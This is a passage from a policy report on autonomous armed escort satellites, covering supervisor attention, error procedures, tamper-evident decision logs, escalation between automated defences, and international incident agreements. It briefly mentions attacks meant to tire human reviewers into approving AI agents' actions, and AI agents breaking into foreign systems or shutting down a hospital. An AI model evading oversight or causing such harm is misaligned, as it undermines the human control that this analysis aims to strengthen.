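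Supervisors' approval rate is a poor measure of their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving things. An enemy could try this in orbit by sending one harmless craft after another past an escort until the escort's supervisor stopped looking closely.

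The best test of whether supervisors catch errors is to insert mistakes into exercises and count how many each crew stops. Hobbs and colleagues recommend early tests with real operators that measure workload, situational awareness and the handover of authority between person and machine. A programme that has not run such tests should not claim in its safety case that a supervisor will catch errors.

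### After an error or near miss

Some mistakes will get through anyway. The procedure below is a proposal, based partly on the lessons of the DART and Hitomi accidents.

| Step | What it involves | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | Disarm the weapon and all others with the same software | An enemy attacks while they are disarmed |
| Preserve data | Copy sensor data, commands, the software version and what the operator saw | Engineers restart the satellite and lose its memory |
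| Inform | Tell the other government what happened and what has been disarmed | Officials wait until they know the cause |
| Investigate | Have people outside the programme and the operating unit examine the raw data | Secrecy rules keep the data from them |
| Correct | Fix the software, the authorisation, the training or all of these | Managers fix only the last fault in the chain |
| Return to service | Obtain a new certificate and a new authorisation | A crisis creates pressure to skip both |

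The same steps should follow a near miss, such as when an escort proposes attacking a harmless satellite and the supervisor refuses. If supervisors accept 8.3 percent of wrong proposals, they will refuse about 11 for every wrongful attack they approve, so a force that investigates only the attacks will miss most of the evidence about its software. Crews will report near misses only if they can do so without ending their careers.

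One escort's mistake can justify disarming all of them, because they run the same software and could all make the same mistake. However, an enemy could provoke an error to disarm the fleet. A commander can reduce the incentive to do so by withdrawing only the permissions that the error calls into question. After a wrongful jamming, for example, the escorts could still record, warn and evade, but would need an officer's approval each time they jam. An escort that is out of contact will not receive a stop order and will remain a danger until its arming period expires.

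If a crisis channel exists, the other government should hear about the error within minutes, because it will otherwise have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. The first message can be short, stating only which satellite was affected and when, that nobody ordered an attack on it, and that the weapon is now disarmed. It should not give a cause, because a wrong explanation would make the next message harder to believe. The message might support a compensation claim, but a claim would do much less harm than retaliation.

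Investigators should not report to the commander who signed the authorisation, because the authorisation may be at fault. In the example of the drifting satellite, the software did what the order allowed. If investigators blamed the software, engineers could spend months retraining it while the words "threatening approach" stayed in every escort's orders.

### A log of the machine's decisions

The tamper-proof log proposed in The Space Review is meant to show investigators what an escort did while nobody was watching. It is part of what the article calls an authority architecture, a set of rules in both doctrine and software that state what a machine may decide, on what legal basis, and who answers for it. The article criticises the Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 for defining orbital warfare without including such rules.

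A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of each entry and store it in the next one. If somebody later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. Anyone who controlled the whole computer could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the satellite should also send the latest one to the ground, or to another satellite, at every contact. A log that grows by one kilobyte a second needs a manageable 86 megabytes or so of storage a day, although images would need far more.

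The log would help engineers learn from errors as well as help investigators assign blame. If it holds the sensor data and the exact software version, engineers can rerun the decision and find which change in the data would have reversed it. It should also record who armed the weapon, under which authorisation, and what the supervisor saw before approving or doing nothing. Otherwise auditors may blame the software for an error caused by a badly written order.

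But the log cannot prevent a collision, because commanders would read it only afterwards. Nor does the prospect of an audit make software more careful, as it might a person. The log also cannot show whether a sensor reading was correct. DART's log, for example, would have recorded that its target was 130 metres away at the moment of impact. Of the article's recommendations, only the decision thresholds in doctrine and the hardware locks could stop a mistaken attack.

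The chain of command is also a questionable sole auditor, because it approved both the weapon and the order. A foreign government would have even less reason to trust a record that the attacker kept. One remedy would be for the owner to deposit the daily fingerprints with a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the weapon from them. After an accident, the owner could release the relevant entries, and the body could confirm that nobody had changed them since the deposit.

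## Notification and agreements between states

A state that tests, locks and logs its own escort satellites still cannot control how another state's software classifies their behaviour. A manoeuvre that passes all of the first state's checks may therefore trigger the other state's automated defences. If both states have such defences, each system may react to the other's reaction.

### How two defences could set each other off

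Suppose State A's inspector satellite is 20 kilometres from State B's missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. B also has an escort satellite guarding the warning satellite from two kilometres away, on the side facing the inspector. At noon the inspector starts a routine move that will take it past the warning satellite at a safe distance of three kilometres. The times and speeds in this example are invented.

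| Time | Event | What could stop the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | The inspector starts moving at 5 metres a second | A notice to B the day before, giving the planned path |
| 12:20 | B's sensors detect the movement but cannot yet rule out a collision, so the escort flies towards the inspector at 10 metres a second | A rule that escorts do not fly towards a visitor |
| 12:21 | The inspector's software predicts a collision with the escort in about 13 minutes and jams its radar | A rule requiring a radio warning before any jamming |
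| 12:22 | The escort's software counts the jamming as a second sign of attack and jams the inspector's command link | A rule that a reaction to one's own move is not evidence of an attack |
| 12:23 | A's commanders lose contact with the inspector, while B's commanders receive an alarm | A crisis line, and a ban on automated destruction that keeps both craft intact until somebody uses it |

Nobody in this sequence intends harm, and neither satellite malfunctions. The escort's software makes a statistical mistake at 12:22 by treating jamming that the escort itself provoked as independent evidence of an attack. With the imaginary sensors used earlier to set a standard of identification, one alarm means a 1 percent chance of an attack, and a second, independent alarm raises it to about 50 percent. But if A's inspectors jam an approaching escort in half of all harmless encounters, the jamming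 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2 (0.99 ÷ 0.5), not by 99. The chance of an attack is then only about 2 percent, so the software overestimates it by a factor of about 25.

The three minutes between the escort's departure and the loss of contact are too short for officials in two capitals to reach each other. The notice is the easiest remedy because A can send it a day in advance. B could also have interrupted this sequence on its own by requiring an officer to approve the escort's departure, since the inspector was still more than 45 minutes from its closest approach, but A has no way of knowing whether B requires such approval.

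### The 2020 Sandia study

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, tried to map this kind of feedback in 2020. Hayden, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020) outlined the project in a July conference talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space*, and Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) produced a paper with the same main title in September. The researchers used system dynamics, which models a problem as quantities that build up or decline and traces how each affects the others. Their four main quantities are a state's ability to fight in space, how threatened it feels, how credible its deterrence is, and how legitimate its responses look to outsiders.

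The paper compares how three design properties of a satellite's AI would affect a confrontation: performance (how quickly and correctly the AI works), vulnerability (how easily an enemy can fool it) and explainability (whether people can learn why it made a choice).

| Performance | Vulnerability | Explainability | Expected deterrence | Expected escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Low | Weaker | More |
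| Low | High | High | Weaker | Less |
| High | Low | Low | Stronger | More |
| High | Low | High | Stronger | Less |

Only the last combination is good on both counts, and the researchers thought it technically infeasible at the time.

The third row is the most relevant to an escort. In its scenario, the AI on State B's satellite correctly detects that a satellite from State A is trailing it, and moves away. A's satellite follows, so the AI moves again, which happens to bring its satellite close to another of A's. B offers no explanation, so A stops trailing but raises its alert level. In the second row's scenario, corrupted data fools B's AI, which reacts late, and B's satellite also ends up near another of A's. This time B sends an explanation, and the researchers expect tension to fall.

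The comparison supports giving notice, but it is weak evidence. Hayden and colleagues drew a diagram of the feedbacks and traced each scenario through it by hand, without running a simulation, so the outcomes mostly reflect what they already believed. The diagram also covers only one state's decisions, so it cannot show how two automated defences would react to each other. The researchers acknowledged this and proposed a two-sided simulation as the next step.

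In war games described in a RAND study, the speed of AI systems led to inadvertent escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) raises the same concern about nuclear forces, but adds that well-used autonomous systems could give leaders more time in a crisis. Software that spots an unusual approach six hours earlier would do that, if it alerts a person rather than acting by itself.

### Existing notices and hotlines

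States already exchange some information about rockets and satellites. Little of it would help the software, or the operator, in the example above.

| Arrangement | Information it provides | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet missile launch agreement, 1988 | Planned date, launch area and impact area of a long-range missile, at least 24 hours ahead | Space launches, and missiles of other states |
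| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Type of missile or space rocket, time window, launch area and planned direction | Launches by states outside the code, and anything after launch |
| UN register of space objects | Launching state, date, basic orbit and general function | Current position and planned manoeuvres |
| Collision warnings | Predicted time and distance of a close pass, with the uncertainty | The reason for the approach |
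| Crisis lines | Whatever officials choose to say | Any direct connection to the weapon |

Launch notices are the most useful kind for a missile defence. A boost-phase system could compare a rising rocket with the announced site, time and direction before deciding whether it is a threat. To do this within 45 seconds, the system must already have the notice in its memory, in a format that software can read. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not prevent a Russian alarm, so delivering a notice to a foreign ministry is not enough.

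The Hague Code is a political commitment with no penalty for ignoring it. The United States and Russia joined at the start, while China, Iran and North Korea were still outside it in 2024. In August 2026, the European Union urged more states to subscribe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. States outside the code can still give notice, as China did when it told the United States in advance about its test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024. But an automated defence cannot rely on such voluntary notices, because it could infer nothing from the absence of one from China.

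The UN register is of little use during an encounter. States need only register a satellite "as soon as practicable", which can be months after launch, and they describe its function in general terms, such as practical uses like weather or communications, that could fit almost any satellite. The register can show whom to contact, though a satellite transferred to a new owner in orbit may have a different operator.

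Collision warnings are the closest thing to a message between machines. The US military compares the predicted paths of tracked objects and sends operators standardised files that their software can read. The predictions go out of date as soon as either satellite manoeuvres, and the two owners may disagree about the danger. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that in the second case the satellite was manoeuvring in a way that China could not predict. The United States replied that neither pass met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact beforehand. An armed escort with the same data might have used force instead of moving away.

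A hotline between states helps only if someone answers it. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link between leaders since 1963, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had one since 2008. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his US counterpart. A call between leaders is also too slow, and involves people too senior, for a misunderstanding about one satellite. A line between two operations centres would be more useful, with staff on duty all night who know each other's routines and have practised calling.

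### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement on how their crews should behave. Ships watching the other side's vessels had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. They had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring near one another, and each side had to announce dangerous exercises several days ahead. The two navies also reported incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them.

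This agreement is a good model for orbit in several respects. It regulated conduct that the other crew could see, without limiting the number of ships or requiring either side to prove that its intentions were peaceful. The yearly meetings let naval officers settle complaints without involving their heads of government, and the agreement survived periods when little else in the relationship worked.

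American and Soviet participants credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with making encounters between their navies safer. It is hard to say how much the agreement itself helped, because the two governments signed it in the same week as the first major limits on nuclear weapons, when both wanted better relations. The agreement also did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

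The comparison is weaker in other ways too. The agreement could build on existing international rules for avoiding collisions between ships, but satellites have no equivalent rules. Captains could communicate using flags, lights and a common radio channel. Satellites have no shared signal meaning "I am passing behind you", and their radios generally accept commands only from their owners. A satellite also can't stop as a ship can, because it continues along its orbit after its engine shuts off.

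The other difference is who interprets the signal. A captain who sees an odd manoeuvre can consider whether the other ship has a broken rudder. An automated escort's software will allow for a fault only if its engineers included that possibility. An agreement for orbit would therefore have to define each permitted manoeuvre in numbers, and both states would need to load those numbers into their software. The 1972 negotiators had an easier task. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, and the final text relied on the judgement of the officers in command.

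China is also not a party to the 1972 agreement. In 2014 the American and Chinese navies, with about twenty others, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea that contains similar rules and a list of standard signals. The code may be a better starting point for space because it shows that the Chinese armed forces will accept this kind of rule, at least when it is not binding.

### Proposed rules for orbit

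The simplest proposal is to announce close approaches. According to The Brussels Times, the European Union told the UN Conference on Disarmament that other states may see these manoeuvres as a threat if nobody communicates the intention first. A UN expert group had already recommended prior notification of space activities in 2013, as Ricci Bitti recounts.

A useful notice would identify the satellite and give its planned path, its closest distance to the other craft, its highest speed relative to that craft, and the phone number of an office staffed at all hours. SpaceX already publishes predicted positions for its Starlink satellites, so the format need not be an obstacle. B's escort could then compare the inspector's movements with the plan and alert an officer only if the inspector departed from it.

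Armed forces will object that notice spoils an inspection, because an owner who knows an inspector is coming can switch off a transmitter or turn a sensor away. Shorter notice, perhaps an hour before the closest part of the approach, would reveal less and still leave time for a telephone call. An attacker could also file a plausible plan and abandon it at the end. At 50 metres a second, the attacker would cover the last three kilometres to its target in a minute.

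Minimum distances between satellites would give states more warning of an attack, but the right distance is difficult to choose. An attacker approaching at 50 metres a second would need almost 17 minutes to cover 50 kilometres. However, several geostationary satellites often share a tenth of a degree of longitude, which is about 74 kilometres wide at that altitude, so ordinary neighbours would violate a 50-kilometre limit. In low orbit, unrelated satellites cross one another's paths at around 10 kilometres a second and could pass through such a zone in 10 seconds. A workable rule would apply only to an uninvited spacecraft that stays close at low relative speed, for example within 50 kilometres for more than an hour, with exceptions for satellites assigned to neighbouring positions.

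The United States would also have to change its practice, since its GSSAP inspection satellites have approached Chinese satellites. Some lawyers would see a fixed zone as a claim to territory, which the Outer Space Treaty prohibits. A state might also assume that it may shoot at anything that crosses the boundary. The agreement should therefore specify the permitted responses to a violation, such as a protest, a warning or a manoeuvre, and should rule out destruction as an automatic response.

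States could go further and ban automated destructive action, so that no weapon could destroy or permanently damage a satellite unless a person had ordered that particular attack. In the example, the two satellites could still have jammed each other, but both would have survived, and their owners could have sorted out the mistake. States with spare satellites would lose little military advantage under such a ban.

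Nuclear policy provides a partial precedent. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House described a narrower agreement, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give up this decision. Limits on automated fire would be harder to agree on because Golden Dome may depend on it for boost-phase defence. The United States would probably insist on an exception for missiles in flight, and China and Russia would point out that an interceptor able to hit a missile might also hit a satellite in low orbit.

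### UN negotiations and the US–China channel

Three sets of talks could produce rules on these subjects. None has yet produced one that expressly covers autonomous weapons in orbit.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (InfoCom, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

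The experts already have a list of "elements for an instrument" to work from, and campaigners had hoped it would lead to a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons much as Directive 3000.09 does, so an escort that chose its own targets would count. Such an escort fits the conference's mandate less clearly, because the mandate concerns "lethal" systems and satellites have no crews. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that approach, most weapons in orbit would face no more than restrictions. The convention applies to armed conflict, so a protocol under it might not govern a mistaken shot in peacetime.

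The UN talks on space clearly cover orbital weapons, but states have barely begun to discuss automation in them. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found that, as of June 2025, multilateral debates had not explored AI's role in space security in any detail. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space replaced two rival groups and has a mandate from 2025 to 2028, with two five-day sessions planned each year from 2025 to 2027, according to nuclear-news' *United Nations Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* (2026). The group can only make recommendations. An earlier UN expert group on a possible binding instrument met in 2018 and 2019 but could not agree on a report.

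The US–China channel is the newest of the three. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI). China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel was still being established. He also expected the two countries to share methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

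Neither the US nor the Chinese announcement mentions satellites or weapons. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to deal mainly with incidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computer systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Company reports would not cover incidents involving an escort operated by the Space Force. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Interference with a missile-warning satellite could reasonably count as such an incident.

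The United States and China could add orbital weapons to an agreement with one sentence, but each would have to admit what it has in orbit. Earlier talks give little reason to expect this soon. People who attended a 2024 meeting in Switzerland told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

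### Positions after the US announcement

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink justified the September disclosure of weapons in orbit as a deterrent. He called the acknowledgement intentional and its wording "very well thought out", according to an American magazine cited in Global Times' *US-claimed deployment of orbital weapons ‘exposes space hegemony’* (2026). He offered no limits on the weapons' use. The main American restraint on anti-satellite weapons is an April 2022 pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. The pledge does not cover weapons in orbit.

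China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space and said that China opposed turning space into a war zone. The ministry's published reply does not include an answer to a reporter's question about whether China had deployed weapons of its own. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, told Global Times that other countries might be "forced to respond". Baptista (2026) also reports in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* that the state news agency Xinhua had warned of a "security dilemma" a week earlier. In Xinhua's account, American weapons would lead other states to arm, and the United States would then treat their weapons as new threats. This loop is the same as in the example of the inspector and the escort, but it takes years.

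Xinhua was responding to Apollo Maneuvers 2026, US Space Command's first live exercise of its kind. The exercise took place in the first week of September and involved satellites in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. The Arms Control Association reports that six allies joined a parallel exercise.

Russia's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for "the complete demilitarisation" of space, according to The Week's *The weapons put in space by US*. Taken literally, that would also end Russia's own military satellites, so the proposal its diplomats had already made in August is more serious. TASS's *Russian envoy cautions US, West against triggering arms race in outer space* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov proposed a binding ban on placing weapons in space and on using force against objects there. VietnamPlus' *SNG cảnh báo nguy cơ không gian bị biến thành chiến trường* reports that Russia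 and six other former Soviet states backed such a ban on 7 October.

The United States on one side, and Russia and China on the other, favour limits that would mostly restrict the other side. The draft treaty that Russia and China proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014 would prohibit the orbiting interceptors that the United States wants, but would let states keep developing ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The American pledge rules out destructive tests of those missiles. Thirty-eight states have made the same commitment, but China and Russia voted against the UN resolution that asked all states to do so. Russia's position is also hard to reconcile with its April 2024 veto of a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty. American officials had earlier accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in space.

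Rules for encounters are more realistic than a ban on weapons in orbit, because they do not require states to give up their weapons or even admit to having any. A ban would solve more problems if states obeyed it.

### Verification

Outsiders can verify some of these rules with radars and telescopes. If a state announces that an inspection satellite will pass another satellite at 30 kilometres, trackers in other countries can check. Any distance limit has to be larger than the tracking error. Public orbital data can be wrong by a kilometre or more, which hardly matters for a 50-kilometre limit but makes a one-kilometre limit unenforceable without better sensors. A state accused of a violation may distrust American tracking data, but observations from companies in several countries would be harder to dismiss.

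A telescope cannot show whether software or a person chose a manoeuvre, though the timing may give a clue. If an escort reacts two seconds after another craft turns towards it, no officer on the ground could have assessed the change and sent an order, so the reaction was probably automatic. If it reacts after ten minutes, an officer may have decided, or the software may have waited. Observation can therefore sometimes reveal automation but can never establish that a weapon has none. Deliberately testing a foreign escort's reactions would mean provoking it, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

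Inspectors could examine a weapon before launch and confirm, for example, that it has a hardware lock that opens only on a coded command from the ground. No government has offered to allow this. Even a thorough inspection would not show whether an officer or a computer on the ground sends the command, and a later update could change anything that depends on software.

A ban on automated destruction would thus rest largely on trust until a wrongful attack occurred. Investigators could then check the escort's log against the fingerprints held by a neutral body to see whether an officer gave the order. A state that had secretly automated its weapons would have a strong reason to withhold the log, but refusing would look suspicious if both governments had agreed beforehand to open their logs.

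Ricci Bitti notes that where trust is low, states can regard transparency measures as a way to gather intelligence. That fear is reasonable for inspections and software, which could expose a weapon's weaknesses. It is much less convincing for notice of a close approach, because the other state will see the spacecraft arrive anyway.
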